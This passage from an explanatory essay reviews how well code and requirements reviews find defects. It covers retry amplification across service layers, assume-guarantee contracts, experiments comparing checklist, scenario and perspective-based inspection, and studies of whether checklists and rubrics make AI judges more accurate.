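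### How one failing request becomes 27

Retries are a common source of combined effects. Suppose an app on a customer's phone, the client, sends a request to a gateway. The gateway passes it to a service, which queries a database. The client, the gateway and the service each try up to three times.

Each of these choices is reasonable. Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, gives the usual calculation. If a call succeeds with probability a, and the caller makes up to n attempts:

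Chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

When a is 99%, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 99.99%, and a third raises it to 99.9999%. A reviewer who saw only the gateway would probably approve its retries, and might have asked for them if they were missing.

Now the database stops responding. The service queries it three times, then returns an error to the gateway. The gateway calls the service twice more, and each call produces three more queries, for nine in all. The client then retries the gateway twice, and each retry produces another nine queries, so the database receives 27 queries for one customer request.

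The load from retries grows quickly with the number of layers, because the attempts at each layer multiply. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers of three attempts each, which increase the load on the database 243 times.

The reviewers' formula is correct only if each attempt fails independently of the last. That is roughly true when the network occasionally loses a message, but when the database is overloaded, the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first and adds to the overload. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives a single-layer example, in which a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100, so it rejects 200, then 300, until it may crash and shift its load to other servers. Waiting longer between attempts is good practice, but Ghadge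 points out that it doesn't remove the multiplication if every layer still retries.

Retries are a kind of redundancy, and redundancy has caused accidents. Dulac and colleagues mention the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

The remedies are simple once somebody has seen the whole chain. Amazon generally retries at a single point. If only the client retries, the database receives three queries instead of 27. Alternatively, each layer can limit its retries to a small share of normal traffic. Ghadge's example is 2%, and if all three layers kept to that limit, the load on the database would rise by at most about 6% (1.02³ ≈ 1.06).

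Once the team has chosen a remedy, even a weak reviewer can help enforce it. The reviewer can answer "Does this component retry, and is it the client?" by reading one file. This is the best case for combining the instructions view with the system-knowledge view, because someone who knows the system can turn a system-level defect into a checklist item. But that person can only write the item if they foresaw the problem or had already experienced the outage.

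### When local checks add up

Local checks can cover a whole system if each part states what it assumes and what it guarantees, and someone checks that these statements match. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) writes this as a contract:

⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

Here C is a component, A is what it may assume at every step, and G is what it must guarantee at every step. A review then has three jobs:

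1. For each component, check that it keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.
2. For each connection, check that what one side guarantees is enough to establish what the other side assumes.
3. Check that the guarantees together give the users what the system is supposed to provide.

Only the first job is local. The frost alarm relies on every number it receives being a temperature, but the function guarantees "an average, or −1 if there is none". A reviewer doing the second job can find this mismatch in a minute, and comparing two sentences takes little skill.

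The retries are harder. Each component could truthfully guarantee that it makes at most three calls for every request it receives. If the database's contract limited it to twice its normal load, anyone who multiplied three by three by three would see the conflict. But a programmer who thinks of a contract as describing what a component returns may leave out how often it calls others. The contracts would then match, and the system would still fail.

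Sometimes the first job can't start until someone has worked out the assumption. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a function, adapted from an AI-written operating system, that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are there. A reviewer who sees only this function may well report a defect, but the function is safe if its callers always supply four readable bytes, a requirement the code doesn't state. The paper's tool has an AI model propose a requirement, starting with the weak one that the memory address must not be empty. A solver then searches for a case in which the function still fails, and the model uses the result to refine the requirement. Finally, the tool checks whether the callers meet it. If code outside the project can also call the function, the requirement remains a condition that those outside callers have to meet.

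AI models write much better contracts when they have to include the assumptions. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) had models turn plain-language descriptions of short programs into formal contracts. When the models wrote only guarantees, 73.6% to 89.0% agreed with the tests, so a reviewer who relied on the tests would have thought most of them were correct. But only 11.5% to 13.0% passed a program verifier, which also covers inputs the program was never meant to handle. When the models included assumptions, 66.7% to 81.1% passed.

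The third job gets the least help from machines. According to *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), most AI-assisted verification stops at single functions and leaves people to judge whether a library as a whole meets its requirements. The paper's own method goes further, producing computer-checked proofs of memory safety for 259 functions and proofs that the libraries' interfaces work together, all under stated assumptions. It proved full functional correctness for only two components.

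None of this would expose a shared false assumption. If every contract in the frost alarm defines −1 as a failed sensor, all three jobs succeed but the alarm doesn't sound in the frost. Engineers also can't write down an assumption they don't yet understand. Dulac and colleagues note that foam had been breaking off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank for two decades without anyone fully understanding why.

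Designers can, however, reduce the number of assumptions that need checking. Dulac and colleagues credit the safety of air traffic control to a design that divides the sky into sectors that hardly interact. The design also sets strict rules for handing an aircraft from one sector to the next and keeps enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake. A controller can manage one sector well without knowing what is happening in most of the others.

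## Do structured reading techniques find more defects?

Researchers have tested the instructions view by giving comparable reviewers the same document but different instructions, then counting the defects each group found. Many of these experiments build on one that Porter, Votta and Basili published in 1995. In that experiment, 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three inspected requirements for two control systems. The document for a water-level monitor had 24 pages and 42 known defects, and the one for a car's cruise control had 31 pages and 26. The defects were already in the original documents or were introduced accidentally when the researchers adapted the documents to a standard format.

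All readers received a classification of defects, and the unstructured readers received nothing else. Checklist readers all used the same list of questions, drawn from several industrial checklists. In the scenario teams, each member followed a procedure for finding a different class of defect. Everyone read alone for up to two hours, and then each team met to compile its list of defects.

Each team inspected both documents. Teams that started with scenarios had to use them both times, because the researchers feared that people who had learned a procedure would keep using it unnoticed after switching. The other teams could change technique between documents. If the teams that started with scenarios happened to include unusually able people, their ability would have improved the results for scenarios on both documents.

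Porter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with six teams, made up of 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table gives the teams' average recall, which is the share of known defects they found.

| Document | Readers | Unstructured | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level monitor | Students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Water-level monitor | Professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
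| Cruise control | Students | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Cruise control | Professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams did best in every row. Compared with the other two techniques combined, scenarios raised recall from 35% to 51% among the students and from 21% to 38% among the professionals. Students did about as well without the checklist as with it, and professionals did significantly better without it, although each figure for the professionals averages only two teams. The professionals did worse than the students with every technique, perhaps because most of each document used a formal tabular notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

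The scenarios addressed only about half of the defects that the checklist covered. According to a project page at the University of Maryland, scenario readers found more of the defects their procedures targeted and no fewer of the rest. In the earlier model of two readers, by contrast, such a narrow focus makes each reader miss more defects outside the target. If the Maryland result holds generally, focused instructions work better than they do in that model.

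Later experiments have not always found the advantage. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original experimenters' materials and found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. Laitenberger and colleagues mention another student experiment that also failed to confirm the advantage. Both sets of experimenters noted that the participants lacked experience of the subject matter and "had to learn too many new things" at once. Cheng and Jeffery tried a different kind of scenario, each about one element of a system, such as its inputs or its files. Participants who read without a structured technique found more defects on average than those who used scenarios, which Cheng and Jeffery attributed to differences in experience.

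### What the meetings added

Porter's study also tested Fagan's belief that reviewers find most defects at the meeting. The experimenters compared each team's final list of defects with the lists its members had made alone. They counted a defect that first appeared at the meeting as a gain, and one that a member had found but the team never reported as a loss.

| | Gained at the meeting | Lost at the meeting | Net change |
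|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.9% | 7.2% | −3.3% |
| Professionals | 5.0% | 6.7% | −1.7% |

The percentages are shares of all known defects. Porter and colleagues treat the net change from two hours of discussion by three people as indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that others at the meeting sometimes talk a reader out of a real defect, and that readers sometimes can't reconstruct what they saw. Losses may be greater in industry, where a week or two often passes between reading and meeting, compared with a day or two in the experiment.

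This is one of the more dependable findings in the field. Fusaro and colleagues replicated it, though the same study did not confirm the benefit of scenarios. At Bosch, the meetings produced very few gains or losses. But the figures count only real defects, so they don't show how many false alarms a meeting removes.

### Perspectives at NASA

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 in a second run in 1995. They compared it with the developers' usual technique, which relied on a set of concerns NASA had accumulated over the years. Each person read four requirements documents over two days. Two were generic, for a cash machine and a parking garage, and had 29 and 27 planted defects. The other two described flight software and had 15 planted defects each.

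The developers worked alone, and the researchers simulated three-person teams afterwards by merging their lists of defects. A perspective team had one designer, one tester and one user, while a team for the usual technique could be any three people who had used it. The table gives the percentage of planted defects found.

| Run and documents | Teams, usual | Teams, perspectives | Individuals, usual | Individuals, perspectives |
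|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 44.3 | 52.9 | 20.6 | 24.9 |
| 1994, flight software | 30.1 | 31.3 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| 1995, generic | 48.2 | 62.4 | 24.6 | 32.1 |
| 1995, flight software | 79.3 | 85.3 | 47.2 | 51.2 |

Each person appears in many simulated teams, so an ordinary significance test would treat the same few readers as a large sample. The researchers instead checked how often a random regrouping of the readers would favour perspectives as strongly as the real grouping did. For the generic documents in 1995, the 14 readers could be divided into groups of eight and six in 3,003 ways, and the real division gave the second-largest advantage. The advantage on the flight documents that year was also significant (p = 0.039). In the pilot, the advantage on the generic documents was significant only by a looser standard (p = 0.066), which the researchers thought reasonable for such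 a small run, and the advantage on the flight documents was not significant (p = 0.434). For individual readers, only the improvement on the generic documents in 1995 was significant.

The order of the readings is a serious weakness. Everyone used the usual technique on the first day and a perspective on the second, because the researchers thought that people couldn't unlearn a procedure. No control group used the usual technique on both days, so practice could account for some of the improvement. A control group would have cost at least $500 a day per developer, and its members would have learned nothing new.

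The order within each day also matters. On the first day, people read a flight document and then a generic one. On the second day, they read the generic one first. If readers tire, they will do better on generic documents on the second day whatever technique they use. Basili and colleagues thought their results made this effect plausible.

About 20 years later, the blog *The Shape of Code* published a reanalysis of the original data from Basili and colleagues, using a regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. The type of document and the order in which it was read predicted how many defects a reader found, with readers doing better on the first document of the day than on the second. The reading technique made no noticeable difference to the number of defects found, though it was one of several predictors of false alarms.

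This considerably weakens the result for individuals. It does less damage to the result for teams, which tested the main hypothesis and which the regression did not examine. Tiredness can't explain why teams also did better on the flight documents in 1995, since people read those in the second slot on the day they used perspectives, but practice still could. The experiment may also have understated the benefit, as some developers admitted drifting back to their old way of reading.

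### Perspectives at Bosch

The best evidence for perspective-based reading comes from an experiment at Bosch Telecom, which Laitenberger and colleagues built into a 1998 training course for 60 professional developers. They ran it three times, with 20 developers each time. Every developer used both the checklist and a perspective, on different modules of C code from Bosch's own products. To vary the order, they had ten developers in each run start with the checklist and the other ten with a perspective.

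The modules had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 defects each. The module's author or another very experienced developer had planted defects that testing usually finds but a compiler would not. The experimenters formed teams of one code analyst and one tester, and compared what the two had found using perspectives with what they had found using the checklist. Average team recall ranged from 58% to 78% and was higher with perspectives in all three runs.

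| Run | Extra recall with perspectives | Effect size (g) | Reading time per person, checklist | Reading time per person, perspective | Time saved per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 points | 0.79 | 115 min | 146 min | 18 min |
| First replication | 9 points | 0.42 | 119 min | 133 min | 24 min |
| Second replication | 15 points | 1.06 | 168 min | 151 min | 7 min |

The effect size g is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much teams vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Multiplying g by the standard deviation gives the percentage points in the table, and the same calculation on the time figures gives the minutes saved.

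Laitenberger and colleagues report a mean effect of 1.08, which sounds larger than these figures. They calculated it with a formula for paired measurements:

d = difference between averages ÷ (standard deviation × √(1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between a team's two scores, and a small further correction adjusts for sample size. If the same teams tend to do well under both techniques, r is high, so the divisor shrinks and d grows. This is a sensible way to analyse such an experiment, but it would be misleading to compare 1.08 with effects from studies that used separate groups. The mean of the ordinary g values is about 0.76, which is still substantial.

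Using perspectives took longer in two of the three runs, but teams found enough extra defects that they spent 7 to 24 minutes less per defect, counting both reading and meeting time. Bosch estimated that finding and fixing a defect during integration testing cost 5,000 German marks, so catching the additional defects in review probably saved far more money than the extra time cost.

The study is a quasi-experiment because developers were not randomly assigned to groups. They attended when their schedules allowed, so one group might have been more able than another. But every group used both techniques, so a more able group would raise the scores for both. The result could still be misleading if, for example, groups happened to be especially good at the modules they read with a perspective. That could happen in one group, but it is unlikely to have happened repeatedly.

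The choice of defects raises a stronger doubt, because it may have favoured the perspectives over the checklist. The people who planted the defects chose ones typical of those that testing finds, and one of the two perspectives has the reader write test cases. The study also had no group that read without a structured technique. Before the course, Bosch's developers had only checked code informally at their desks, and having 60 engineers do that again would have cost too much. So the results show that perspectives beat a checklist, but not that either beats a developer's own judgement. More developers found the checklist easiest to use (57%) than the perspectives (18%).

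### An experiment that favoured the checklist

Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues got a different result in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, which tested 59 third-year students at Osaka University. The students inspected design diagrams for a seminar-booking system or a hospital system, each with 15 planted defects. 21 students used a checklist of 20 questions, and the other 38 read from the perspective of a user, a designer or an implementer. On average, checklist readers found 70% of the defects and perspective readers found 69%.

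The similar detection rates, 69% for perspective readers and 70% for checklist readers, are misleading because perspective readers saw only the diagrams relevant to their role. They spent 51 minutes on average, at 10.2 minutes per defect, so each found about five defects. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes, at 6.2 minutes per defect, so each found about ten. The 69% therefore seems to be a share of the defects in the diagrams that a perspective reader received, while the 70% is a share of all 15 defects.

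The same restriction probably explains why simulated three-person teams did better with the checklist. Only the user read the activity diagrams, and only the implementer read the component diagrams. Together, these diagrams held 7 of the 15 defects, and all three members of a checklist team read them. If each reader independently finds 70% of the defects in a diagram, three readers together miss about 3% (0.3³), compared with 30% for one reader.

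The researchers compared billions of possible groupings of these teams, and the checklist did better in 98% of them for the seminar system and in nearly all for the hospital system. The groupings all reuse the same 59 students, so they provide much less evidence than billions of independent comparisons would. The experiment mainly shows the effect of giving up overlapping coverage within a team, and provides less evidence about whether a perspective helps someone read a given diagram.

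All these experiments count trivial and critical defects equally. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin considered importance in their comparison on the taxi system, and found that usage-based readers were better and faster than checklist readers at finding the defects most critical to users. The ranking of use cases may explain much of this, since it shows readers what users care about. *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) describes a replication, but it was not an independent check because two of the three original researchers took part.

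### Does a checklist beat no checklist?

Comparing checklists with unstructured reading may be the most practical test for AI review, because a checklist is the easiest structure to add. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) had 20 final-year students in Nigeria inspect a 156-line Java program for matrix arithmetic with 18 planted defects. The ten students who used a checklist found 35% of the defects and the ten who read without one found 43%, a difference the researchers judged not significant (p = 0.267).

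Their test is poor, though. They arranged each group of ten into simulated teams of one, two, three and four people and compared the four team averages, so the one person in the smallest team counted for a quarter of the group's result. The published individual scores average 45.6% without the checklist and 33.3% with it, and an ordinary t-test on those 20 scores gives a p-value of about 0.005. At face value, this means the checklist made these students worse, but 20 students and one artificial program can't support much generalisation.

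Other student experiments have favoured checklists. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites one by Oladele and Adedayo in which checklist readers found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. A checklist both tells reviewers what kind of defect to look for and lists specific questions, and Braz and colleagues' own experiment separates the two. They recruited 150 people online, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java that handled user registration. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak.

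| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The plain instruction had a very large effect. Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12% without the instruction to 54% in the three groups that received it, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure refers to odds.

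Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, even though both contained questions about the two flaws and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the code. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the password in the log, the estimates are compatible with the longer checklist having any effect from cutting the odds of detection by more than half to nearly quadrupling them. Still, a checklist that comes close to identifying the defect should have produced a visible improvement if attention had been the remaining problem. Many participants who missed the weak algorithm after being told to look for security flaws said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it, which fits the ability view.

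The experiment measured only whether people found these two flaws. A reviewer told to look for security flaws might raise more false alarms or overlook other defects, and the results don't show how often either happened.

### Why the results differ

Pooling experiments has not settled whether structured techniques find more defects. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, Hayes combined five experiments on scenarios for classes of defect and found an overall advantage that chance is unlikely to explain, but its size varied greatly. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison of 31 data sets, 21 from requirements and 10 from code, in which checklists were the most effective technique. Comparisons across experiments can mislead because checklist readers in one study may have had easier documents than scenario readers in another. Experiments that compare techniques on the same documents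 deserve more weight.

The type of document does not fully explain why results differ. Perspective-based reading did badly on design diagrams in Osaka, but Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also describe an 18-participant experiment on design diagrams in which perspective teams were 41% more effective than checklist teams. Fusaro and colleagues used the original experimenters' kit and still got a different result.

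The baseline that a new technique is compared with matters more. Bosch's perspectives were compared only with a generic checklist, and Porter's professionals did about nine percentage points worse with a checklist than without one. If Bosch's checklist was equally unhelpful, much of the 9 to 15 points that perspectives gained there could be due to a weak baseline. Porter's scenarios are better evidence for the instructions view, because they also beat unstructured reading.

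Training probably explains some of the rest. Bosch's developers took a two-and-a-half-day course, while the Osaka students heard about 20 minutes of explanation. At NASA, results improved after the researchers added a training session before every document, though they also shortened the flight documents and moved people to a quiet classroom. Someone who is learning a procedure while struggling with an unfamiliar notation may have little attention left for finding defects.

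The remaining concern is bias, because some researchers worked on several of the studies. Basili worked on both the original scenario experiment and the one at NASA, and Laitenberger worked on the NASA experiment, the one at Bosch and the successful one on design diagrams. The University of Maryland's page describes the replications, including Fusaro's, as consistent with the original findings, although Fusaro and colleagues reported no benefit from scenarios. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because the graders at NASA did not know which technique each reader had used, and Lanubile worked on both the NASA experiment and the failed replication.

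A more charitable explanation is that people who invent a technique write better instructions for it and teach it better. In that case the benefit is real but hard to transfer, and a team that writes its own scenarios for an AI reviewer may not get the improvement Bosch did.

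## Do less able human reviewers gain the most?

Some experiments on reading techniques found an average gain, but an average gain doesn't show that structure can stand in for skill. If a procedure raises everyone's recall by ten percentage points, weak reviewers do better work but stay exactly as far behind the strong ones. The instructions view needs weak reviewers to gain more than strong ones. An experimenter can test this by having both groups work with and without the procedure, then calculating:

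Extra gain for weak reviewers = (weak with − weak without) − (strong with − strong without)

Wong and Wilson mention that training researchers call this the aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that how much people benefit from training depends on the knowledge and skills they bring to it.

Weaker reviewers' extra gain is hard to measure because it depends on four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants. Detecting an extra gain of ten points therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size. The experimenter also has to measure skill separately from the review. If "weak" means anyone who did badly without the procedure, some of those people will have been unlucky, and they will tend to improve next time whatever instructions they get.

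In the 1995 experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, scenarios raised recall by 16 points among the students and by 17 among the professionals, who were the weaker group on those documents. The one-point difference in this rough comparison is negligible, though only six teams of professionals took part.

### Does a technique cancel out experience?

Before the experiment with 60 developers at Bosch, Laitenberger tried perspective-based reading there with 11 developers. The technique's guidance was supposed to make reviewers' results independent of their experience. The developers reviewed code from three perspectives, and the results of those who knew the programming language or the application did not differ significantly from the results of those who didn't.

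With only 11 people, this result means little. If six had the relevant experience and five did not, an ordinary t-test would have only about a 20% chance of detecting even a large advantage of 0.8 standard deviations. The advantage would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial also can't show whether experience would have mattered without a perspective, because all the developers worked from one.

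Carver drew a similar conclusion from a larger set of studies, writing that, for many kinds of experience, a technique "neutralizes the difference in performance among inspectors". In two groups of Brazilian undergraduates, for example, students who felt more comfortable reviewing requirements usually found more defects, and the only exceptions were among students using perspectives.

Those students took part in a series of four Brazilian repetitions of the NASA experiment. Graduate students and professionals took part in the later two, and the fourth group had the most experience. The table gives the percentage of defects that readers found in the requirements for a parking garage and a cash machine.

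| Group | Garage, checklist | Garage, perspective | Cash machine, checklist | Cash machine, perspective | Average change with perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduates) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 7.5 | 11.7 | +2 points |
| 2 (undergraduates) | 13.5 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 12.3 | +2 points |
| 3 (more experienced) | 14.5 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 6.6 | −2 points |
| 4 (most experienced) | 17.7 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 10.3 | −7 points |

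The undergraduates gained about nine points more than the most experienced group, as the instructions view predicts. But most of that difference comes from the experienced readers doing worse, which doesn't help anyone who needs the defects found. With perspectives, those readers found fewer defects than the undergraduates in both documents.

The groups also received different instructions. The undergraduates had to work out for themselves how to analyse the document, while the more experienced groups followed a step-by-step procedure. So either their experience or the detail of the procedure could explain why the more experienced groups did worse. After talking to the participants, the researchers suspected that the instructions didn't match the groups' experience, because detailed steps get in the way of experienced readers and inexperienced readers need more of them.

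Carver tested this idea in a graduate class at the University of Maryland in 2002. All the students inspected the garage requirements as testers. Some used instructions that let them write test cases by any method they knew, and others used a version with a step-by-step method. Carver counted students with more than a year of industrial testing as experienced. There were too few of them to split between the two versions, so they all used the one without steps, and they found 22.1% of the defects. Inexperienced students found 20.6% with the steps and 26.5% without them, the opposite of what Carver expected, but the difference almost disappeared when Carver removed two outliers.

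Nobody can calculate the extra gain because no group of experienced students used the steps. Carver turned to earlier studies for comparison, but experienced readers with detailed steps in those studies had found anything from 8.7% to 27.1% of the defects in the same document. Some of the students said the document was so simple that they would have found most of the defects they reported without any technique, although they had missed more than 70% of the defects in it.

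In another class, Carver tried to give students experience by having them watch an inspection before doing one. The 26 students worked in pairs. One inspected a document while the other observed, then they swapped roles and moved to a different document. The first readers found 15.8% of the defects and the second readers found 15.7%. Even so, seven of the 13 pairs reported that watching had helped the second reader understand and carry out the steps.

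### A checklist for defects the reader already knows

*Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections* (Cooper, 2010) reports an experiment with all four groups that the calculation needs. The participants were 41 computing students and recent graduates, 36 of whom had never worked as developers. Each participant inspected four small Java programs, knowing that every program contained exactly two defects. For two of the programs, participants had a checklist of two questions, and one question pointed to one of the defects. No checklist covered the other defect.

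Cooper varied familiarity through practice exercises. Before the test, each participant inspected two other programs and then saw an explanation of their defects. These defects were the same type as those that the checklists could cover in two of the four test programs. The table shows how many of the 41 participants found each defect.

| Checklist | Had practised on this type of defect | Found the defect a checklist could cover | Found the other defect |
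|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 13 | 24 |
| No | Yes | 17 | 29 |
| Yes | No | 19 | 22 |
| Yes | Yes | 23 | 18 |

The checklist helped six more people find the covered defect in both groups, those who had practised on that type and those who hadn't, so the unpractised gained no more than the practised. But practice was a weak stand-in for skill, since it consisted of two short exercises and had no significant effect of its own.

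The checklist also made people significantly less likely to find the defect it left out. Across both columns, participants found 83 of 164 defects without a checklist and 82 with one, so the checklist redirected their attention without increasing the total. Detection of the omitted defect fell more among people who had practised (from 29 to 18) than among those who had not (from 24 to 22). This difference could be chance (p = 0.176), but Cooper suggests that guidance should cover what a reviewer doesn't already know, because repeating what they do know may narrow their focus too far.

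Of the 41 participants, 27 thought the checklist had helped them. Cooper attributes this to reviewers noticing the defects they find but not noticing what stopped them from finding others. If so, favourable reports from people who use checklists are poor evidence that checklists work.

### Following a procedure also takes skill

A procedure can't help reviewers who are unable to carry it out. Usage-based reading, for example, depends on tracing a use of the program through its code. Cooper asked ten people, five of them industry professionals, to do this for a small audio player. They had a diagram of the main steps and had to list, in order, every line that would run when the user skipped to the next track. The program had only 193 numbered lines, but participants listed between 33% and 85% of the correct ones, and on average 48% of the lines they listed did not belong. At one point the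 code calls a function that has a general and a specialised version. Seven of the ten began with the general version, although the diagram showed the specialised one.

A reviewer who makes such mistakes while following instructions may carefully examine the wrong code. The weakest reviewers would then gain the least, as the ability view predicts. This explanation also fits the two student experiments that did not confirm the benefit of scenarios. Laitenberger and colleagues note that the participants in those experiments lacked experience with the subject matter.

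Cheng and Jeffery's finding that unstructured readers did better than scenario readers is harder to interpret. They suggest that differences in experience explain it, which is a convenient explanation for a disappointing result. If they are right, experience mattered more than the scenarios did, but the comparison can't show who benefits from scenarios because the groups differed in both experience and instructions.

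Perhaps structure most helps reviewers of intermediate skill, who can follow a procedure but haven't yet developed a good one of their own. None of these experiments compared enough skill levels to test this.

### How much depends on people and how much on process

Sauer and colleagues theorised that review performance depends mainly on expertise, but direct measurements of experience have found only weak effects. Among Wong and Wilson's 192 undergraduates, the correlation between reviewing experience and real defects found was 0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation. Only a quarter of the students had any reviewing experience, and the average was three months. The correlation with training was slightly higher, at 0.21, but not significant, probably because only 36 students had received any training. Wong and Wilson also didn't compare reading techniques, so we can't tell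 from their study whether structure would have helped the inexperienced more.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied professionals at Lucent for 18 months as they built a compiler with more than 55,000 new lines of code. The study covered 88 inspections of about 300 lines each. For each inspection, the researchers randomly assigned one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, except that a team of four was always the only team. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 developers. When two teams read the same code, the code's author sometimes had to fix the first team's defects before the second team started. The reviewers had no checklists or special roles while reading.

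Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs didn't help either. Making the author fix the first pair's defects before the second pair began doubled the typical time from the request for an inspection to the end of its meetings, from about ten working days to 20, with no clear benefit. Reviewers rarely found the same defects, so duplicated effort can't explain why the larger teams did no better. But teams of four rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of these were real defects.

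Meetings also looked more useful than in the earlier experiments. About 30% of the defects first came up at the meeting, compared with 4% to 5% of known defects in the scenario experiment. Porter and colleagues did not measure how many real defects the meetings lost, so the net benefit is unknown. Some of the gain may have come from spending more time on the code. Porter and Votta's *What Makes Inspections Work?* describes an experiment with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals in which people who read alone twice found more defects than people who read alone and then met.

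The number of defects found varied a lot between Lucent's inspections. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) looked for the causes in a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. Porter and Votta report that the code's size, its function and the particular reviewers together explained 50% of the variation in effectiveness, while process structure (the number of reviewers, teams and repairs) explained 3%.

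This is good evidence against expecting much from reorganising a review, but weaker evidence for the ability view. The 50% combines the effects of people and code. With 11 reviewers and 88 inspections, some of it may also be chance, because a statistical model with many predictors will fit some noise. But the reviewers were developers with similar backgrounds and at least five years at the company, so a more varied group might have differed more. The figures also don't cover checklists or scenarios, because nobody at Lucent used them. Porter and Votta conclude that better individual reading techniques are a more promising way to improve inspections than further changes to the process.

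### Less experienced reviewers, but not harder work

These studies often used inexperienced reviewers but rarely gave them work beyond their ability. Cooper's test programs had at most 15 lines, and one defect was a division that dropped the decimals. The students may have missed it, but they could have written the program themselves. Carver's readers inspected requirements for a parking garage, a system most people can picture. At Lucent, few reviewers were highly experienced in C++, but most of the colleagues whose code they read had a similar background.

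A reviewer who overlooks a rounding defect will usually recognise it once someone points to it, but one who can't follow a proof may not recognise a defect in it even then. None of these experiments measured whether instructions help such reviewers. To find out, an experimenter would have to choose reviewers who had already failed at the task and give instructions to half of them. This is easier with AI models, because an experimenter can first have each model attempt the same tasks alone.

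## Do checklists and rubrics make AI judges more accurate?

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's work. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the work and gives it an overall score. A rubric-based judge instead answers a list of narrow questions about the work, and a program combines its answers into a total score. This is checklist-based reading with a model as the reader, so if the instructions view is right, it should help weak judges most.

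### How a list of answers becomes a score

Experts can write the criteria, or a model can generate them from the task. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an automated version. A large model reads a user's instruction and writes yes-or-no requirements for the response, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?", each with a weight from 0 to 100. A judge model then scores the response from 0 to 100 on each requirement. Its scores vary from one attempt to the next, so the method averages 25 of them. If a program can check a requirement exactly, its result is averaged with the judge's score. The total is a weighted average:

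Score = sum of (weight × item score) ÷ sum of weights

By the paper's own definition, a response is acceptable only if it meets every requirement on the list. A weighted average doesn't enforce that. Suppose two programmers submit versions of the frost alarm, and a judge answers every question about them correctly:

| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the valid readings | 100 | Yes | Yes |
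| Leaves out failed sensors | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Sounds the alarm below 2°C | 100 | No | Yes |
| Includes tests | 75 | Yes | No |
| Explains the code in comments | 50 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 76% | 71% |

Version A wins even though it is an alarm that never sounds. Rejecting any version that fails the third criterion, whatever its total, would prevent this, but then a single mistake by the judge on that criterion would be enough to reject good work.

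### The same judge with and without a checklist

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI judges, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, using six methods. Without a checklist, the judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

In one task, judges picked the better response in each of 885 pairs on which human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. Six of the eight judges did better with any of the six kinds of checklist than with none. But the small judges improved only slightly, even with a checklist written by a stronger model, which counts against the instructions view. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that judges may already consider most of the listed points.

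In the other task, judges scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. For every judge, at least one checklist worked better than having none, and at least one worked worse. Inconsistent human scores may partly explain these mixed results. The correlation between the expert raters was only 0.353 on the easier half of the tasks and 0.519 on the harder half, and no checklist can make a judge agree closely with labels that noisy.

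Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using the checklist only where a judge's ten unaided verdicts differed. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist when judges compared pairs of responses, but in none when they scored responses individually.

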